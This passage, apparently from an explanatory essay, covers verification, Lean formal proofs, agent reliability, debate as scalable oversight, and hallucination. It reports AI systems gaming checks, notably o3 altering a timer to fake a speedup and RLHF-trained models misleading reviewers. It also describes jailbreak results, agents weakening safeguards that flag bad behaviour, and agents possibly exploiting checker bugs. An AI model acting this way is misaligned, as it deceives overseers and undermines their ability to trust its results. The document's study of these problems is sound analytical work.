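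A developer can make accepted answers more reliable by improving either the model or the verification. If longer reasoning raises the share of right attempts from 1% to 20%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 17% to 83% with the same verifier. With a second verifier, if each accepts 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers will pass both. Then, even when only 1% of attempts are right, 80% of accepted answers will be right. But if both verifiers make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing.

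A search that learns from the verifier could be even less reliable, because it might find the kinds of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. DeepSeek-AI faced this problem in training, so for reasoning tasks it avoided learned scoring models and compared final answers with known ones. For general requests it had to use models of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Training with known answers worked well for short, definite answers but did not extend easily to long-form writing.

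### Better answers without a complete search

Extra computation improves language models as it improved game programs, but a language model's search doesn't prove that it missed nothing important. The checkers search finished when it had an answer to every reply that mattered. A language model's search finishes when the model writes an answer or reaches its computation limit, even if the lines of reasoning it didn't explore were relevant. On 10% of the 2024 AIME problems, all 64 of R1's attempts were wrong, and those failures don't show whether more attempts would have found the answer.

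Reasoning doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the worst case either. DeepSeek-AI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Without a separate safety filter, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 17.6% to 36.4% for V3. OpenAI found the opposite pattern after training o1-preview to reason about its safety rules. On a set of jailbreaks and other difficult requests, o1-preview answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The two companies used different tests, and their models differ in more than reasoning. Both results are averages over chosen prompts, so they don't show how the models would behave in the worst case.

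Test results now depend on how much computation the tester pays for. In The Transcript Desk's interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown argues that developers should report scores at a range of budgets. He is particularly concerned about tests of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. He says in his lecture that these tests usually cost less than $100 to run, while a government could spend $10 million on the same model.

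Models also work on problems for longer than they used to. Brown says that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Software built around models can now keep them working for days or weeks. If a system can work for a month, he says, the only sure way to learn how it will behave by the end is to run it for a month.

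## What has search with a proof checker achieved in mathematics and software?

Formal proof largely avoids the problem of verifiers that accept wrong answers, because a proof assistant accepts a proof with a gap or false step only if its core has a bug. In 2026 AI systems used proof assistants to produce the first complete computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is widely considered the longest in mathematics. Programmers have begun to use the same approach for software. In both fields, someone still has to check that the proved statement is the intended one.

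### A proof as a game

Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. A user proves a statement in Lean by giving commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. In the lecture *Lean*, the system's creator, De Moura (2026), calls theorem proving a game. A position is the list of open goals, with the facts available for each, and a move is a tactic. The player wins when no goals are left. The referee is the kernel, Lean's small trusted core, which checks the finished proof regardless of how it was found.

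The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a very short example, a proof that if two statements p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. Lean writes "and" as ∧.

| Move | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | if p ∧ q, then q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | assumes p ∧ q and names this fact h | q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | splits the goal into its two halves | q; p |
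| `exact h.right` | proves q with the right half of h | p |
| `exact h.left` | proves p with the left half of h | none |

If the player tries `exact h.left` one move too early, Lean reports an error, because the left half of h proves p and the goal is q.

The search for a proof branches in the same two ways as the search in checkers. When several tactics are available, only one has to work, just as a player needs only one good move. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof, just as a player needs an answer to every reply by the opponent. But a tactic can contain any formula, so the number of possible moves is unlimited, and a proof can be any length. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a statement is false. When a search succeeds, the proof usually takes far less computation to check than to find, whereas the checkers result seems to have no short proof that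 could be checked this way.

### From AlphaZero to AlphaProof

DeepSeek could not get AlphaZero's method to work on ordinary text, partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. In Lean each tactic is a step, and Lean rejects invalid ones immediately. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this to apply AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It learns as follows:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, in many versions, which gives roughly 80 million statements.
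2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one. A neural network reads the open goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses these suggestions and estimates to decide what to try next.
3. When Lean accepts a proof, the network trains on the tactics that worked, which improves the next round of searches.
4. For a very hard problem, the system generates a large number of variants, such as special cases, and trains on those before returning to the original.

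AlphaZero could create its own practice by playing games, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove. The first step supplies them by translating problems into formal language. Translation errors do little harm during practice, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that the prover can try to prove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an error would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the questions by hand.

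AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including the hardest, and a separate DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total. Nature published DeepMind's paper in November 2025, according to the Lean project's news page.

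### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts how hard people had to work to check attempted proofs. People submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year after a prize was announced in 1908. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, and published the first correct proof in 1995.

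In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following a published simplification of Wiles's argument. The proof contains about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a project to write such a proof, compiled the code and confirmed the result. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, that the work adds essentially nothing to the mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem. He considers it important because AI can now convert thousands of pages of published argument into a form that a computer can check.

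Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after the team switched to a platform called Prove2Me. Researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped build Prove2Me, and the lab describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent can take an unproved statement and prove it from simpler ones, which then become goals for other agents. The checkers project divided its work between a manager and solvers in much the same way.

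In October, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, completed an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

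The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument and uses a different route. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the old proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

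The pace surprised people working on the same problem. Fifteen people had spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a team based at Tsinghua University that used AI to prove that theorem and three later ones in about seven months. In early September, a member of the team said the full classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced its proof less than eight weeks later.

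### Unreliable provers and reliable proofs

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes their reasoning from the run. On the last day, one agent admitted that, as a reviewer, it had approved a false statement because it had argued one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. That evening, an agent found that it had approved another false statement after cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation.

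These mistakes could waste time but could not make the theorem false. If nobody had noticed them, agents would have kept trying to prove statements that have no proof, and everything that depended on those statements would have remained unproved. Chinook's estimates were harmless to the checkers proof for the same reason. The only mathematics humans wrote for the Fermat proof was the one-line statement of the goal, although they sometimes suggested priorities.

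An exact checker also makes long searches worthwhile on very hard problems. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a verifier passes 5% of the wrong ones, only about 2% of the answers it accepts are right, whereas an exact checker accepts only right answers. The system still needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find a right answer, but the checker can identify it.

Prove2Me checked each theorem separately and assumed the simpler statements it relied on, so it was not an exact checker of the whole proof. Two false theorems that each relied on the other would pass this check, just as two wrong entries in a checkers table can support each other. The team therefore recompiled every theorem from source after the last goal was proved, and tested that no theorem depended on itself, even indirectly.

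Formal proof is the strongest case for applying the methods that solved games to general-purpose AI. General-purpose models wrote the Fermat proof, and the task met every condition that made the game of checkers provable except a manageable size. The models chose their proof steps well enough to make up for the larger size. However, the guarantee covers each finished proof, not the system that wrote it. The checkers program can always secure at least a draw, but no theorem shows that Claude will find the next proof.

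### What a check in Lean establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

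This is what one would expect, but it is weak evidence by itself. There was only one original error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so the error could easily have fallen among them by chance. A better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI had warned that some of the unchecked results "could have issues", according to its notes as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

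Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result.

The first is whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem whose conditions nothing can satisfy. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

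The amount that someone must read to rule out such slips varies enormously.

| Statement | What a reader must check beyond Lean's main library |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | almost nothing, because a program confirmed that it matches the library's own version |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | up to 10,000 lines or more |

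Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of all the exceptional groups in Axiom's list. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. This is a good argument against most errors, but not against a definition that is too broad, because an entry that fits many groups makes the list easier to prove complete.

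For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did.

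The second question is whether the code compiles. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The other two questions appear in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, in which a website applies all four to its own proofs. The third is whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom that asserts the theorem, so a reader should check the list for anything unexpected. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The fourth is whether a second, separate checker accepts the proof.

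Six checkers accepted all 26 proofs on the website, but two of the proofs no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 descriptions on the site claimed more than the proofs established. None of the faults was in a proof. Buzzard says that for many of OpenAI's results nobody had yet asked all four questions, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

When formal mathematics is produced faster, people have more trouble keeping up with reading it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warns that a careless one would be more likely to do lasting damage than good. A definition that nobody has read could become the basis of thousands of later theorems.

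### Bugs in the referee

A bug in the kernel could let Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's users had found very few such bugs before 2026, when AI agents found several in a short time. Agents that write proofs might discover a bug and exploit it instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that this worry has remained theoretical, because he has not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

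The remedy, as with the checkers tables, is to repeat the check with a different program. In October 2026 Lean began shipping with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is itself a verified program. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one.

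This removes programming mistakes in the checker as a source of error, but con-leche still runs on Lean's own compiler and supporting software, which might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the new version follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to go unnoticed. The official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, so con-leche's users still rely on that kernel to some extent.

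In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Con-leche was one of the programs the Lean community used to confirm the proof.

### From theorems to programs

A program is also a mathematical object, so one can prove that it meets a specification for every permitted input, which tests can't do when there are too many inputs to try. The obstacle has been the amount of work such proofs take. The best-known example of a program verified this way is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers finished their main proof in 2009. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites their finding that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. The proofs had more than 20 times as many lines as the program.

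Adam Langley expects language models to change this. He argues that once the statement being proved is right, the form of the proof hardly matters. Code has to be clear so that people can maintain it, but a clumsy proof protects users as well as an elegant one. He does allow that a well-organised proof saves work, because engineers have to repair proofs whenever the program changes, and that a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Language models should make the repairs much easier.

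De Moura (2026) reports that in February a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Such programs needn't be slow. Con-leche, a proof checker, verifies Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

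These are individual successes, so they don't show how often an attempt fails or how much help it needs. The evidence is better in mathematics, where Axiom's prover is listed with 264 solutions on Lean's public leaderboard of difficult problems. Larger software projects are still under way. In April the messaging service Signal and two partner organisations announced a plan to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean* that the protocol protects the messages of more than 100 million people.

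Ordinary applications are harder to verify completely. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes how a programmer wrote a standard demonstration website entirely in Lean, and concludes that the site could be made correct by construction only "partly". Lean checks a few marked properties each time the code builds. For the rest, the programmer relied on the usual tests, which send requests to the server and click through the pages in a browser.

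### How a proved program can still be wrong

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. Lean would accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Even if the specification also required the output to have the same length and the same distinct values as the input, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3.

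| The specification requires | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| ascending order | an empty list |
| ascending order and the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
| ascending order, the same values and the same length | 1, 1, 3 |
| ascending order, with each value as often as in the input | none |

Only the last version requires the answer to be 1, 3, 3, but it still doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program that tries every order until it finds a sorted one would satisfy it, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. The last version also doesn't specify how to order ties, so if the program sorts emails by date, two messages from the same day may swap places every time the user opens the list.

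A similar problem arises with compression. A natural requirement is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without saving any space.

An AI system that searches for any program that satisfies the specification is more likely to find such gaps than a person who knows what sorting is for. The same kind of search can help repair a specification before anyone relies on it, because each absurd program that satisfies it points to a missing requirement. This works well for sorting because everyone can see that an empty list is the wrong answer. For a payroll system or a medical device, someone who knows the job has to judge whether each program's behaviour is absurd.

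## What happens on tasks whose results no program can check?

Nobody can write a specification for some kinds of work, such as a logo, a market report or a plan for an experiment, so a person has to judge the result. General-purpose agents have become much better at such work since 2025, but they still fail often. Their exact failure rate is hard to measure because the people and programs that judge the work also make mistakes.

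### What the measurements cover

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a test of ordinary paid work. It uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's version at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

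Even the best agent therefore fell short of the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. The score also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same projects on another run. If every project had an independent 41.3% chance of success each time, only about 1% of projects would succeed five times in a row. If the agent always succeeded at the same projects, 41% would. Rabanser and colleagues repeated their tasks and saw agents fail at many they had solved before, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 41%.

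METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports models' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To measure it, the researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of several working days for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

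The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor can also represent different amounts of progress. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

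METR also set a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models did improve at test design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

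OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks without human help when given work by the company's own researchers. It groups the estimates by how long the task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

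OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and weak research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

### How errors build up over a long task

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

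Error correction can change this a great deal. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the share of errors that the agent notices. If it repeats a step whenever it notices an error, the chance that the step leaves an error behind is

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

The table shows the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error when *e* is 1%.

| Share of errors noticed | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
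|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.004% |
| half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could work for days despite many mistakes because Lean rejects every invalid step. On open-ended work, an agent usually has to notice its own mistakes, and the misjudgement that caused a mistake may also keep the agent from noticing it. Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong customer.

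Errors are often not independent either. If one misread instruction spoils every later step, the errors cluster in a few runs, and more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts.

OpenAI's estimated success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would if agents made errors independently and at a constant rate. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would become about 21%, but OpenAI estimated 35%. Agents may be correcting some of their mistakes, or each group of tasks may include both easy tasks and tasks that no current agent could do.

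A slow decline also means that an agent fails at many short tasks. METR describes the relationship with the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log<sub>2</sub>(H / t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups, the October figures give a b of about 0.46 and a horizon of about 2.2 hours. An 80% chance of success then requires tasks about eight times shorter than that, or roughly 16 minutes.

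The technology writer Ramez Naam also arrived at a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

The comparison has weaknesses. Sixteen minutes is far shorter than any task in the two groups used for the calculation above, and METR did not measure the longer horizons directly. They come from converting a general index of AI capability into hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success, however short the tasks. Even so, an agent's time horizon on a benchmark is a poor guide to how long a task people can safely leave to it at work.

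### Marking schemes, model graders and human reviewers

One substitute for an exact checker is a written marking scheme, which replaces a single broad judgement with several narrower ones. For a report on where to open a shop, the scheme might require a comparison of three sites, the rent for each and a clear recommendation. Graders will mostly agree on whether a report meets these requirements, but a report with invented rents can also meet them. Requiring accurate rents helps only if someone looks them up, and the scheme still won't cover problems its author did not foresee.

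A language model can apply such a scheme to thousands of answers at little cost. This works best when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. In METR's philosophy task, models were worse than people at grading, which suggests that recognising a good answer isn't always easier. If the grader and the model that wrote the answer share a misconception, the grader will approve the mistake. As with any imperfect verifier, generating more answers until one passes doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right.

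Human experts can notice faults that nobody thought to list. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". Such reviews are slow and expensive, so most organisations can afford them for only a sample of the work. If 20 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error and an expert reads a random 50, the expert will read one of the 20 on average. This gives a rough idea of the error rate but leaves most of the bad reports in use.

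### Scoring well without doing the job

Training and search both favour whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of which met the stated terms of a task but not its purpose. The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could either put everything away properly or push it under the furniture. In one of the real cases, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to fake success.

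The collection also includes AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both brilliant moves and exploits. The rules of Go decide whether a strange move helped to win the game, but in open-ended work, a strange answer with a high score could be a discovery or the result of a flaw in the scoring.

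Language models also do this. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model altered the timer so that the program always appeared fast. It used similar tricks in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, and in under 1% of runs on another set.

Human reviewers can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that people would prefer, then gave reviewers a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Reviewers' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks.

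An agent can also interfere with the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been pursuing their tasks too persistently, but the effect on the monitoring was the same either way.

### Debate as a two-player game

If a judge can't tell whether a long answer is right, a second AI system might point out what is wrong with it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, turned this idea into a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses, so debate is a zero-sum game, like checkers and two-player poker.

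Debate could help a judge check the total of a ledger with about a million entries, even if the judge has time to look up only one. One debater states a total, and the other disputes it. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge confirms that the two add up to the claimed total. The second debater picks the half whose subtotal it considers wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up.

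If the claimed total is wrong, at least one of its two subtotals must be wrong, so an accurate opponent can follow the error down to a false entry. If the total is right and the first debater gives true subtotals, the opponent cannot find a false entry. The honest side wins in both cases, and the judge checks 20 additions and one number instead of a million numbers.

The general argument treats the possible statements as a game tree. The first debater can win if

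there is a statement s<sub>1</sub> such that, for every reply s<sub>2</sub>, there is a statement s<sub>3</sub>, and so on, such that the judge accepts (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>).

The checkers proof follows this pattern. A judge with limited time and help from one system can decide questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that the judge can check quickly. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This class covers everything a computer can solve with reasonable memory, however long it takes, including who wins any game that lasts a reasonable number of moves. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

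The judge sees only one path through the tree, so a finished debate does not prove that the winning answer is correct. The result is trustworthy only if neither debater could have done better by making different statements. Irving and colleagues suggest training the debaters by self-play, but KataGo reached superhuman strength that way and still had weaknesses that amateurs could exploit. Similarly, debaters trained against each other could both miss the same error, and then neither would point it out.

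The judge must also decide the last small dispute correctly. This is easy when the dispute is about a number in a ledger, but harder when it is about a claim such as "customers will like this design". Irving and colleagues bet that refuting a lie is generally easier than defending one. If people reliably prefer certain falsehoods, making debaters more skilled will only help them use those falsehoods.

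The most serious theoretical objection is that an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, each of which seems 99% certain. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. But an opponent who challenges one step will be wrong 99% of the time, so the honest debater may lose even when they know that the conclusion is false.

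Two papers give partial answers. In the original theorem, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to find the right statements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which a manageable amount is enough, even against an opponent with far more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses hidden errors by having one debater break a claim into parts and the other assign probabilities to them. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The theorem can't establish that real arguments about medicine or business meet this condition.

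The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters had access to the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, chosen by Monte Carlo tree search. The judge was a neural network that received only those pixels. With six pixels, it identified the digit correctly 88.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, which made honesty much easier to enforce than it is in ordinary language.

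In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. They could support their claims with quotations that a program had confirmed were in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. On this kind of question, the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which supports the central assumption that skilled debate favors the truth.

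Debate has helped less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on a wider range of questions, including mathematics and programming, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results for other tasks were mixed.

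In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such methods succeed as the supervised system becomes stronger than its supervisor. With a gap of 400 points on the rating scale used for chess, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%, supervision by debate succeeded about 52% of the time. In the three other games they tested, supervision succeeded less than 14% of the time.

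These experiments all measured average accuracy on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. None establishes a worst-case guarantee, and their results may not carry over to work where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence for a gap. Models that complete day-long software tasks produced no test designs that METR's staff considered useful. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real assignments than on the checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

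It is harder to show that the gap is growing. Naam's analysis supports the claim that it is, since the ratio between the extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal one has roughly tripled since June. But that ratio depends on the same conversion from a capability index into hours. Performance on open-ended work is clearly improving too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven. Performance on checkable work could be improving even faster, but there is no common unit for comparing a share of freelance projects with a time horizon in hours.

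"Open-ended" also covers very different kinds of work. A freelance project on the Remote Labor Index comes with a client's brief and a professional's finished version, so reviewers can compare a model's work with both, whereas a new research direction comes with neither. The large gains have come on work that people can judge fairly easily, even though no program can. The evidence of weakness is strongest on work that experts would need a long time to judge. Training may explain part of the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

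## Are language models the wrong basis for reliable AI?

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. This is usually called hallucination. Some researchers think it follows from how language models work, and that the models can therefore be at most a step toward AI that people can trust. Others blame how developers train and test the models, or think that software around a model can catch its errors.

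### Schaeffer's criticism and his product

Jonathan Schaeffer left the University of Alberta in 2024 and now runs Synsira, which sells an AI program called Kind. "I'm unhappy with the way that AI is going these days," he says in BetaKit's *Former Amii founder launches privacy-first AI that keeps user data local*.

Schaeffer's complaints in 2026 are more about how companies build and sell AI than about the design of neural networks. In an interview summarised in *Why “Trust Me” Is the Most Dangerous AI Feature* (Milstein and Schulte, 2026), he argued that hallucination distracts people from bigger risks, such as losing control of their data and relying on systems that gradually weaken their judgement. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a podcast by Solomon Williams (2026), he discussed the gap between what AI systems appear to understand and what they actually do. In his own *Canada, AI, and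 Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he called for accurate tools that keep data local and said the point was to steer AI better, not to slow it down.

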